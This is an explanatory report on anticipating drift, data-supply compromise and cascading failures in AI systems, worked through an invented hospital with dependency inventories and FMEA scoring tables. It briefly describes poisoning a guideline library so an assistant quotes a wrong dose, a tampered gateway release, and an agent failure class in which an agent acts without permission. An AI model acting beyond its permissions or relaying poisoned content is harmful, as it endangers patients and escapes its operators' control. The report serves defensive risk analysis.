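# Anticipating failures of AI systems: model drift, compromised data supplies and cascading failures

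## What anticipatory risk analysis is and the three failures it looks for

Anticipatory risk analysis is a structured search for ways a system could fail, done before a failure happens and repeated as the system changes. Engineers developed its methods for weapons, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and researchers are now adapting them to artificial intelligence (AI). In AI systems, it matters most for three kinds of failure that tests before launch tend to miss: performance that decays over time, data or software altered before it reached the system, and faults that spread from one system to another.

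On March 26, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a change to its programming assistant, Claude Code, with a bug that its checks had missed. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. The change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the bug made the software clear it again at every later turn. The assistant kept working with less and less of this record, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff. The fault was outside the model, in the interaction between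 three pieces of software, and appeared only in sessions that had gone idle. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

Two other changes that spring also lowered quality, for different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general but uneven decline. Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce it. Afterwards the company gave the faulty change to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Someone could therefore have found the bug in advance, although it is much easier to find when the reviewer is handed the faulty change than when they must pick that change out of hundreds.

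### Testing, red-teaming and investigation

Anticipatory risk analysis is done before testing, to find situations that nobody has thought to try. A test shows only how one version of a system handles the chosen inputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

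In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and look for weaknesses. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. But its findings depend on who is on the team, how many rounds it gets and what tools the model can use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low. A red team that concentrates on attackers may also overlook failures that need no attacker, such as those caused by a change in the kind of patient a hospital admits.

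Accident investigation examines much of the same material as anticipatory risk analysis. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) describes it as working backward from an incident through the model's behaviour, the data pipelines, the software and the setting in which people used the system. An analyst working before an incident lacks the investigator's logs and known outcome, and so can never show that the list of possible failures is complete.

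### The basic terms

A hypothetical hospital uses three AI systems. A deterioration-alert model scores every inpatient's risk of suddenly getting worse. A language-model assistant answers clinicians' questions from a library of treatment guidelines. It reaches the library through an open-source gateway, free software that passes requests between them. A bed scheduler uses the output of the other two systems to decide where to place each patient.

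A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to a loss someone cares about. In the hospital, one hazard is a patient deteriorating without any staff knowing. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) separates the hazard from the risk, which adds a judgement of how likely and how severe the harm is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "hazard" differently, to mean any event or activity that could cause harm.

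A failure mode is a specific way in which a component stops doing what it is meant to do. The gateway might return last year's version of a guideline, or the alert model might score patients on a new drug too low. Analysts distinguish hazards from failure modes because a hazard can arise when no component has failed. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and does the work incorrectly, though an engineer examining each part alone would find no fault.

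A control is anything that prevents a failure, reveals it or limits its harm. Examples include a nurse's routine round and a rule that the scheduler may not move a patient out of intensive care without a doctor's signature.

A system's operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which somebody has shown it to work. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence of reliability stays valid only while these remain materially unchanged. If the invented hospital opens a children's ward and connects it to an alert model that its staff checked only on adults, the model is outside its envelope even though nobody has changed its code. Khlaaf goes further, arguing that risk assessment becomes intractable for general-purpose models without a defined envelope because they have too many possible applications to examine.

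### The three failures

- Model drift is a change in a deployed model's performance over time because the world, the data or the model itself has changed. Example: the hospital replaces its oxygen sensors ward by ward, and the alert model, which learned from the old readings, misses a few more patients each month.
- A compromised data supply chain is one in which the data goes wrong somewhere among the people, sources and steps through which training data and reference data reach an AI system. The deliberate form is data poisoning: altering data so that a model trained on it, or reading it, behaves as the attacker wants. Example: someone edits a dosing table in the guideline library, and the assistant quotes the wrong dose with a correct-looking reference. Tampering with software on the way to the system, such as a new release of the gateway, belongs to the same analysis.
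- A cascading failure is a failure in one part that causes failures in others, which may cause more in turn. Example: the alert model scores sick patients as stable, the scheduler moves them out of monitored beds, and the model then has fewer readings from which to correct itself.

People often confuse cascading failure with common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a cause, such as the same supplier or the same training data. Suppose the hospital adds a second language model to check the assistant's answers, but both products run on the same underlying model and misread the same table. Cutting the connection between parts is often the best remedy for a cascade, but it would change nothing here because neither error caused the other. The hospital would need a checker with different weaknesses. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running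 on the same model tended strongly to fail together, so it is wrong to multiply their failure rates as if they were independent. Buying from two suppliers may not solve the problem either, since Bengio and colleagues report signs that separately developed models process information in similar ways. The two kinds of failure can also combine, as when one supplier's outage takes down the alert model and the assistant at once, and the scheduler then fails without them.

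Drift, compromised data and cascades have enough in common that it is practical to analyse them together. All three can begin after the hospital has approved the system, when the evidence behind the approval is already ageing. They often begin outside the model, in a sensor, a document library or another department's software, so an evaluation of the model alone can miss them. They can also go unnoticed once the system is in use. A typical dashboard shows whether the service is running, how fast it answers and how many error messages it produces, so it would show no problem if an assistant quickly quoted a poisoned dosing table without producing an error message.

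The three failures can also look alike and make one another worse. A slow fall in the alert model's accuracy might come from new sensors or from corrupted records. If the records are corrupted, retraining on recent data, the usual fix for drift, would train the next version on them, so an analyst who looked only for drift could make the hospital less safe. The Claude Code episode was a milder case, in which separate causes combined to produce one confusing symptom.

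### Where the methods came from

Most of the methods are decades older than the AI systems analysts now apply them to. The US military published a guideline on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949 (Rausand and Haugen, 2020, *History of Risk Assessment*). In FMEA, analysts list how each component can fail and what effect each failure would have, then rank the failures. The method suits equipment with many parts that wear out or break.

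For missiles, the US Air Force needed to know which combinations of small faults could produce one intolerable event, such as an unordered launch. According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs devised the fault tree in about 1961 for the Minuteman missile's launch control system. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Boeing then applied the method to the whole missile and, from about 1966, to commercial aircraft.

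In chemical plants, trouble often starts when a flow, temperature or pressure departs from what the designers intended. Imperial Chemical Industries developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in 1963 to look for such deviations systematically, according to a history by TU Delft. Nuclear engineers also wanted probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees together with event trees. An event tree is a diagram that works forwards from a starting event through the controls that might stop it.

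The engineer Nancy Leveson later developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which addresses a weakness in the component-based methods. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that many modern accidents come from unsafe interactions between components that are each working correctly. STPA therefore looks for unsafe instructions and missing feedback between the parts of a system, including its human operators.

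Specialists disagree about how many of these inherited methods suit AI. Khlaaf objects that FMEA and fault trees were developed for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of its design and will fail again whenever the same conditions return. This is a strong objection to borrowing failure rates, but a weaker one to listing the ways a system could fail. Pan and colleagues keep FMEA for AI and extend it to interfaces, memory and the conduct of AI agents. By contrast, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets aside FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP in favour of STPA and two related methods. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which risk diagrams suit which classes of AI risk.

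### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The best-known argument for looking ahead comes from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, which describes an "evidence dilemma". Precautions against an emerging risk may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes responding to this dilemma by building channels for sharing information and assessing risks early, using the structured methods of nuclear safety, cybersecurity and flight control. This statement of research priorities was drafted for a conference in Singapore in April 2025 and revised with comments from its participants, more than 100 people from 11 countries.

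Both documents concern general-purpose AI and harms to whole societies, but the dilemma also exists on a smaller scale. If the invented hospital waited for proof that the alert model had drifted, that proof might come only after patients were injured, while double-checking against every imaginable failure would use up the nurses' time. Analysis is a small burden compared with either, and it can show which precautions are cheap and easy to reverse. This argument does not establish that structured methods find more failures in AI systems than experienced staff would find by thinking hard, and there is little evidence that they do. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 described most risk management efforts for general-purpose AI as "not yet validated, standardised, or widely used", and a year later Bengio and colleagues still found limited evidence that such practices work in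 the real world.

Song and colleagues also reported that these methods were not yet widely used in AI risk assessment. Koessler (2023) had made the same complaint two years earlier in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewing ten techniques from other industries and urging AI developers to adopt them. Koessler remarked that risk professionals outside AI would find these techniques obvious.

As of late 2026 the finding needs a qualification, because AI companies have widely adopted threat modelling, which maps how a harm could come about, and catalogues of risks, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Some of these frameworks still sort risks by what a model can do, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes, and checking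 the model remains the dominant approach at the frontier. FMEA, fault trees and STPA appear mostly in research papers. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) judged AI risk modelling to be "still in its infancy". In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues called current practice insufficient and pointed out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

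Outside reviewers also rate AI companies' risk assessment poorly. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in July for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The highest grade for risk assessment was a C+, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received, and four companies failed. The grades are the panel's judgement of mainly public evidence, so they do not show which methods the companies use internally. The institute also found that the companies' newer and fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

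The 2025 finding therefore still holds for methods that trace faults through components and their interactions, but no longer for threat modelling. This leaves a gap for drift and cascades, because threat modelling, as Touzet and colleagues define it, usually starts from an adversary who means to cause harm, and a change such as new oxygen sensors involves no adversary. Most of this evidence also comes from the companies that build the largest models. It reveals little about whether hospitals that buy AI systems carry out any such analysis of their own sensors, libraries and schedulers, which the model's developer has never seen.

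## Setting the limits of the analysis and mapping what the system depends on

An analyst cannot look for failures in parts that nobody has written down, so the first task is to decide what counts as part of the system and then list what the system relies on.

### The hospital and its three systems

The invented hospital has 400 beds. Every figure given for it is invented too.

A medical software company supplies the deterioration-alert model, which runs on the hospital's own servers. Every 15 minutes the model takes each inpatient's pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level from the bedside monitors, recent blood tests from the laboratory, and long-term illnesses from the diagnosis codes in the patient record. It calculates a risk score from these data. A high score triggers an alert on a nurse's phone, and every score goes to the bed scheduler.

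The guideline assistant, which a contractor set up, has more parts. When a doctor types a question, the open-source gateway passes it to a search index of the guideline library. The contractor built the index with an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. The gateway sends the question and the passages from the search to a language model that an outside company, Provider A, runs on its own computers. If Provider A does not respond within ten seconds, the gateway sends the same question and passages to Provider B, the hospital's second choice. The doctor sees an answer with references, but not which company's model produced it.

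The bed scheduler comes from another supplier. It combines the risk scores with the assistant's summaries of how closely each condition needs monitoring, and proposes a bed for each patient. A bed manager accepts or overrules the proposal, and a doctor must sign before anyone leaves intensive care.

The map also includes people who never see a score or an answer but whose work can change what the AI systems do. Pharmacists edit the guideline library, clinical coders enter the diagnosis codes, and IT staff install new versions of the gateway.

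### From losses to data flows

The analyst starts with the losses to avoid, because they determine which details matter. The hospital names three: a patient is seriously harmed by late or wrong treatment, outsiders obtain patient records, or the hospital turns away emergency patients despite having free beds. Model inaccuracy does not belong on this list because it matters only if it leads to one of these losses.

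The hospital next records what each system is for and the operating envelope in which it has to work. Pan and colleagues say the envelope should cover users, inputs, tools, expected changes in the system's surroundings and the attacks it may face. For the assistant, the hospital lists qualified clinicians, questions about adult patients, a library updated within the past month, and Provider A's model. Nobody has tested the assistant with Provider B, so it operates outside its envelope whenever the gateway switches to that provider.

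The hospital must also define failure. Pan and colleagues count an unauthorised action or a privacy breach as a failure even if the final answer is correct. They count a system as successful when it recognises that it lacks support for an answer and hands the question to a person. An assistant that finds no guideline and refers the doctor to a pharmacist has therefore succeeded. Recording this as a failure would encourage the contractor to make the assistant guess.

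The analyst then draws the data flows, with an arrow for each transfer and a note of what it carries. It helps to follow one patient from admission to discharge instead of copying the suppliers' diagrams. Doctors' questions sometimes contain patient details, so one arrow leaves the hospital for Provider A. Another runs from the scheduler back to the alert model, because a patient's ward determines how often the monitors take readings. No supplier's diagram would show that arrow, because the two systems are connected by where the patient is placed rather than by a cable.

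### The dependency inventory

For each item on the drawing, the analyst records its source, the version in use, who can change it, how often it changes, whether anyone announces the changes, and what happens if it is missing or wrong. "Missing" and "wrong" need separate answers because missing data often produces an error message and wrong data often does not. Here are eight invented entries from the hospital's inventory.

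| Dependency | Source and version | Who can change it | How often, and with what notice | If missing | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A's language model | Provider A; the name stays the same when the model changes | Provider A | Every few weeks; notice of major releases only | Gateway switches to Provider B | Answers get worse with no error message |
| Provider B's language model | Provider B; version unknown | Provider B | Unknown; notices go to a former employee | No second choice if Provider A fails | Doctors rely on a model the hospital never tested |
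| Gateway | Public code repository; version 4.2 | Volunteer developers, hospital IT staff | Monthly; public release notes | Assistant stops | Questions go to an old copy of the library |
| Package that the gateway installs | Public package registry; newest version at each installation | A developer unknown to the hospital | Irregularly; no notice | Gateway does not start | Malicious code could copy passwords |
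| Guideline library | National guideline bodies and hospital pharmacists; each document has a date | Three pharmacists, the contractor | Weekly; notice to pharmacists only | Assistant answers from the model's general training | Wrong dose with a correct-looking reference |
| Embedding model | Free download; version 2 | The contractor | Yearly; no notice | Search stops | Search finds less relevant passages |
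| Diagnosis codes | Records department; 2026 code list | Clinical coders, the record system's supplier | Yearly, plus local changes; notice to billing staff only | Alert model assumes no long-term illness | Some patients score too low |
| Oxygen sensors | Manufacturer; two models in use | Hospital engineers | Ward by ward over a year; notice to ward managers only | Alert model reuses the last reading | Scores shift on some wards |

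In four of the eight rows, someone announces the change, but not to the people who run the AI system that depends on it. Adding one of them to a mailing list would fix this.

The diagnosis codes are easy to miss because the records department does not think of itself as supplying an AI system. Suppose it merges two codes for kidney disease into a new one. Billing still works, but the alert model does not recognise the new code and scores these patients as if their kidneys were healthy. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, warn that a source system can change what a field means without any version change in the software that reads it. The change then enters the data unnoticed unless that software records the state of the source at the time. The hospital could record this by storing the version of the code list with every record.

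A hosted model can also change without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. A customer can restore its own earlier instructions and settings, but not a model that the provider no longer offers. Cesarano and Monperrus also point out that instructions, filters and search indexes all depend on the model they were prepared for, and that no standard file records these pairings. For instance, an index works properly only with the embedding model that built it. If the contractor updates one without the other, the search still runs but gives worse results. The version column should therefore also record which combination the hospital tested together.

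The gateway's developers, not the hospital, chose to include the package. To measure how much software arrives this way, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical AI system from 48 open-source projects. The projects directly named 4,664 packages, and following those packages' own requirements brought the total to 11,508. For each line of code in the chosen projects, these dependencies added nearly four more. Cesarano and Monperrus did not follow indirect requirements for components written in C and C++, so the true totals are higher. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to publish a tampered release of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway.

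*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) describes a case very similar to Provider B's. An imagined hospital chatbot normally uses a medical model but silently switches to a general one when the medical model is unavailable. A hospital that knows about the second model can require a visible notice whenever the chatbot uses it, so that doctors can adjust how much they trust the answer.

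### What an AI bill of materials contains

Suppliers can provide part of the inventory as a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software, including the components of those components. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) in July with partners abroad. It applies to AI software too but leaves AI-specific details to other guidance.

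The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on AI bills of materials in May. It lists 50 fields in seven groups, covering the document, the whole system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. For a model, the fields include its producer, version, training methods, known weaknesses and any earlier model it derives from. They also include a hash, a short code computed from the model file that shows whether anyone has altered the file. For a dataset, the fields include its source and the methods used to collect and label it.

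These fields cover source and version well, but they help much less with the rest of the hospital's inventory. None of them records how often a supplier changes a component or whether it gives notice, and no supplier can know what a wrong answer would do on a particular ward. A supplier's document would also omit the hospital's own sensors and codes. The working group considered a field for how much a system decides by itself but left it out for now, so a scheduler that proposes beds and one that assigns them automatically could have almost identical documents.

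Cesarano and Monperrus object that AI bills of materials describe components one at a time and do not connect them. The G7 list, published a month later, partly addresses this with fields for what a component includes and what it derives from, but it has no field for pairings such as an index and its embedding model.

The list is also voluntary, so Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that it cannot serve as a baseline. They also argue that fields such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently, and they found no broad agreement on what an AI bill of materials must contain. A hospital that asks for one without specifying its contents may receive almost anything, and would do better to write the fields it needs into the purchase contract.

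A bill of materials can look complete and still contain almost no information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Only 39% of the documents named any dataset, and 17% gave technical limitations. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text there. The tool probably caused some of the gaps, because it found no statement of intended use for any model, and it is hard to believe that so many publishers all left this out. The study is therefore better evidence of what a buyer gets from automatic generation than of what publishers have written. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*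 (2026) points out that a filled field may also be wrong.

### Categories, and how much a buyer can see

Researchers have proposed several ways to divide up an AI supply chain, and a hospital can use any of them as a checklist. Sheh and Geappen divide it into data, models, programs and infrastructure. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) uses almost the same four categories, but separates making a model from using it. It also lists parts that buyers tend to overlook, such as the filters that screen questions and answers, each of which has its own dependencies and updates. Cesarano and Monperrus divide the chain by stage of work, from collecting data through training to daily use, and add a layer for software that all the stages share. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sets out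 five layers, from hardware to user interface, and adds "grey zones" where responsibility is unclear, including hosted models, open-source packages and AI tools that staff use without permission.

Sheh and Geappen's version is probably the most useful for the hospital because it also assigns roles, and each role gives the hospital somebody to ask. Data, for example, has creators, aggregators who define a collection, hosts who store it, and users who select it. For the guideline library, the creator is the national body that writes a guideline, the host is whoever stores the files, and the contractor who connected them to the assistant is a user. The hospital is also a creator, since it produces the records that the alert model uses. Sheh and Geappen add that AI systems often need cleaner data than people do. A doctor may know that a blank field means "not yet tested", while a model may treat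 it as a normal result. Sheh and Geappen have not yet evaluated how well the scheme works in practice.

Categorising dependencies cannot make suppliers more open about them. When Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, 78% reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The sample is tiny, and people are poor judges of what they cannot see. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) gives a more concrete figure from a trial at a large software company, where public interfaces and automated web searches filled 40% of the fields for other companies' models. The two figures measure different things, and neither comes from a hospital. Sheh and Geappen observe that most developers of large general-purpose models allow little or no tracing of their own suppliers.

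The hospital should therefore expect to know a lot about its own part of the system, less about its direct suppliers, and very little about anything beyond them. Where it cannot find an answer, it should write "unknown", as in the entry for Provider B, because a blank could also mean that nobody asked.

### Where to draw the boundary

The narrowest boundary would include only the alert model. A thorough analysis within it could still miss the new sensors, the merged kidney codes and the bed manager who trusts the scores more at three in the morning. It would also miss a doctor who, tired of the slow assistant, asks a chatbot questions on a personal phone.

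If the boundary is too wide, the analysis takes in more than any hospital could examine. The gateway depends on its packages, the packages depend on their developers, and Provider A depends on data centres, chip factories and power stations. Sheh and Geappen compare this to buying organic ice cream, where the buyer does not personally trace the pesticide on the hay that fed the cow. They recommend tracing dependencies to a depth that suits the use and the risk, but give no test for when to stop.

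A workable rule is to follow a dependency one step further only if both of these are true:

- a failure there could lead to one of the named losses in a way that the map does not already show;
- the hospital could do something different if it knew more, such as test, monitor, replace or renegotiate.

If the chip factory closed, the hospital would notice only that Provider A had become slow or unavailable, which the inventory already covers, so the analyst stops at Provider A. The analyst does examine the package, because it runs inside the hospital's network and could expose passwords, and because IT staff can lock its version. The packages it depends on are left to an automatic scanner. At every stopping point, the analyst writes down what the hospital is assuming about everything beyond it.

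The one exception is that, before finishing the map, the analyst asks the direct suppliers which companies they depend on most, since Provider A and Provider B may rent computers from the same company and fail together.

A weakness of the rule is that the analyst must judge which failures could lead to a loss before looking for them. Later findings may therefore change the first boundary.

### Signs that the map is wrong

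Some errors are visible in the finished diagram and inventory. If no arrow returns to an earlier part of the diagram, the analyst has probably copied a software diagram and left out what happens on the ward. If the "who can change it" column contains only company names, nobody has asked which people have the password. An inventory with no "unknown" entries is also suspicious, because suppliers disclose so little.

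Other errors appear only when someone compares the map with the working hospital. The IT department can check network records for outside connections missing from the map. It can also switch off one component in a test copy of the system and see whether anything else stops unexpectedly. A night nurse and a day nurse can each describe what happens after an alert, and if their accounts differ, the map should include both. Sheh and Geappen give an example that would escape most of these checks, in which a tablet update adds AI-based predictive text to the keyboard staff use to fill in patient records. An AI system that nobody chose to buy then helps write the data used by the alert model.

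## Listing how each component can fail

Once the team has the map and inventory, it can ask how each component could fail. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the possible failures in a table, one per row, and then scores each one. The invented hospital's team has a nurse, a doctor, a pharmacist, a clinical coder, an IT engineer and someone from the contractor.

### Filling in a row

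For the effect of the new oxygen sensors, the team writes:

1. Component: the deterioration-alert model.
2. Function: give every patient who is getting worse a high score.
3. Failure mode: it scores some patients too low.
4. Cause: the new sensors read slightly higher than the ones the model learned from.
5. Effect: no alert goes out, and treatment starts late.
6. Existing control: nurses' routine rounds.

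The function comes before the failure mode because the team finds failure modes by asking how the component might fail to do its job, or do it late or wrongly. The last entry covers only controls that already work, not ones the hospital plans to add.

Whether something counts as a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on where the team is looking in the chain of events, as Barsalou (2022) explains in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. A reading that is too high is a failure mode to the sensor's manufacturer but a cause in the hospital's row. A failure mode with several causes needs a row for each, because a control for one cause may not address another. For example, the merged kidney codes could also make the alert model score patients too low, and checking the sensors would not reveal that.

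Here are five of the hospital's rows, all invented.

| Component and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert model: gives worsening patients a high score | Scores some patients too low | New oxygen sensors read slightly higher | No alert, so treatment starts late | Nurses' routine rounds |
| Guideline library: gives the assistant correct guidance | Dosing table contains a wrong dose | Someone edits it with a stolen password | Doctor prescribes an overdose | Pharmacists check prescriptions for high-risk drugs |
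| Gateway: passes on the question and the full search results | Cuts long passages short | New release has a lower length limit | Answer omits a warning from the end of a guideline | IT staff ask ten test questions after each update |
| Alert on a nurse's phone: brings a nurse to the patient | Nobody responds | Phone is charging during a shift change | Treatment starts late | Unanswered alerts go to the ward manager after ten minutes |
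| Backup copy of the library: takes over when the main library is down | Supplies last year's guidance | Nightly copying stopped after a password change | Doctor follows superseded advice | None |

The backup could stay out of date for months without anyone noticing, since nobody reads it until the main library goes down.

### Lists of failures for machine learning

A team analysing a pump can start from decades of records of how pumps fail. AI teams have much less to start from, so researchers have begun to publish partly completed tables.

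In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) apply the method to the making of a machine-learning (ML) model instead of the finished model. They borrow process FMEA, which car makers use for manufacturing steps such as welding. They divide the making of a model into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the model in use, and list ways each step can go wrong, along with known remedies. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team think of other possible failures.

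When developers prepare data, for example, careless handling of missing values can bias the model, so they should use a standard cleaning procedure. When they deploy the model, they may have no way to return to the previous version, so they need to build one. Schmitt and colleagues also advise against letting a deployed model keep learning on its own, because nobody would have tested what it learned. In the last step, a lack of feedback can leave drift undetected.

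The hospital cannot fill in most of this table, because a supplier trained the alert model. It can ask the supplier for its version and complete the rows on deployment and feedback itself. It should read the remedies critically, because some do not fit the failures beside them. For example, the remedy listed for poorly prepared model inputs is to document every change to the data, which would help someone trace the fault later but would not prevent it. Schmitt and colleagues left demonstrating the method's benefits to future work.

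*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, April 2026) revises the method by adding a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. The original sequence began with data requests, so a team could follow it carefully and still build a model for the wrong problem.

The revision adds a step for constructing the ground truth, which is the set of answers a model learns to treat as correct, or the reward signals that guide a model learning by trial and error. If the hospital's supplier labelled patients as "deteriorated" only when they went to intensive care, patients who became very ill but stayed on the ward would count as healthy, and the model would learn to ignore similar patients. The revision also gives new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the usual ones had proved ambiguous for ML development.

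Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues call the method "proven" and illustrate it with autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. These examples are good evidence that teams can use the method, but showing that it finds more failures would require a comparison with teams working without it.

Pan and colleagues start instead from the system in use. Their AI-FMEA, published in September 2026, sorts failures into four levels:

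- Technical components: the model, data or software produces a wrong result, as in drift.
- Operational loop: an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, trusts an outdated memory, skips a check or retries without end.
- Agentic conduct: the agent does something it has no permission to do.
- Network and governance: several agents lose information as they hand work to one another, or copy one another's mistakes.

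A serious incident can involve all four. Pan and colleagues list twelve failure modes with typical causes, warning signs and controls. For example, one warning sign of drift is a rising error rate on a fixed set of test cases, and one sign that an assistant is reading poisoned documents is a document whose origin cannot be confirmed. The list has no scores, so teams can use it as a set of prompts but have to rank the failure modes themselves. Most of the hospital's rows concern technical components, because its systems only answer and propose. If the scheduler could assign beds without the bed manager, the team would need many more rows about conduct.

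### Severity, occurrence and detection

An FMEA can run to hundreds of rows, so the team has to decide which to deal with first. It gives each row three scores from 1 to 10:

- Severity is how bad the effect is. A 10 might mean danger to life without warning, and a 1 an effect that nobody notices.
- Occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise.
- Detection is how likely the existing controls are to reveal the failure in time. This scale runs backwards, so a 10 means that the failure will almost certainly go unnoticed.

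Traditionally, teams multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000, then start with the highest.

The multiplication is the method's best-known flaw. A failure with a severity of 9, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 5 has an RPN of 90. So does one with scores of 3, 5 and 6, even though the first may kill a patient and the second would only annoy someone. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the scores are ranks, not quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

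Because the RPN is a product, it can take only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000, and the effect of a small disagreement about one score depends on the other two. If a row has a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8, raising its severity by one point adds 64 to the RPN. If it has a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8, the RPN is the same, 192, but one more point of severity adds only 24, even though the failure is more dangerous.

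Car makers knew about the problem. According to Quality Digest (2020), their earlier manual already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. In 2019 the American and German industry bodies went further. AIAG and VDA (2019) replaced the RPN with Action Priority, a set of tables in which a team looks up each combination of scores and finds "high", "medium" or "low". Severity counts most and detection least. SAE International (2021) then introduced the method into its own FMEA standard. This is the part for severities of 9 and 10, as Barsalou gives it:

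| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The team must either act on a high-priority failure or write down why the existing controls are enough. It should do the same for a medium-priority failure and may do so for a low-priority one. The potentially fatal failure with an RPN of 90 now gets a medium priority, and the annoying one gets a low priority.

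Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores to compare the two systems. About 8% of the combinations with a high priority had an RPN below 100, so a team that acted only on RPNs of 100 or more would have missed them. Such a cut-off was still used in *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026), where a hospital team examined failures with an RPN of at least 100 to keep the number manageable.

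The hospital's five rows, with invented scores, come out in a different order under the two systems.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert model drifts | 9 | 6 | 8 | 432 | High |
| Backup is out of date | 7 | 3 | 10 | 210 | Medium |
| Gateway cuts passages short | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 | Medium |
| Nobody responds to an alert | 9 | 5 | 4 | 180 | High |
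| Someone alters a guideline | 9 | 1 | 7 | 63 | Low |

The unanswered alert moves from fourth place into the top group, which seems right because it happens fairly often and could kill a patient.

After scoring, the team gives each action an owner and a date, then scores the row again once the action is complete. If IT staff add a daily check that compares the backup with the main library, the backup's detection score might fall from 10 to 2 and its priority to low. Its severity would stay at 7, because outdated advice is just as harmful when it gets through. Lowering the severity usually takes a design change, such as a backup that refers the doctor to a pharmacist instead of answering once it is more than a month old.

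Action Priority corrects the weighting but still depends on the same three guesses. If the detection score of the potentially fatal failure were 4 instead of 5, its priority would drop from medium to low and nobody would have to act. The tables also rank actions, not risks, so they don't show how much more dangerous one high-priority row is than another. Their most serious weakness for AI systems is in the bottom row, where an occurrence score of 1 makes the priority low however severe the effect. The altered guideline has a low priority for this reason, but its priority would be high if the team had given it an occurrence score of 2.

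### When past frequency misleads

The hospital's team gave the altered guideline an occurrence score of 1 because nobody had ever tampered with the library. Engineers often base occurrence scores on past incidents, and AIAG and VDA offer a table based on incidents per thousand vehicles. This works when thousands of nearly identical parts fail for reasons that stay the same.

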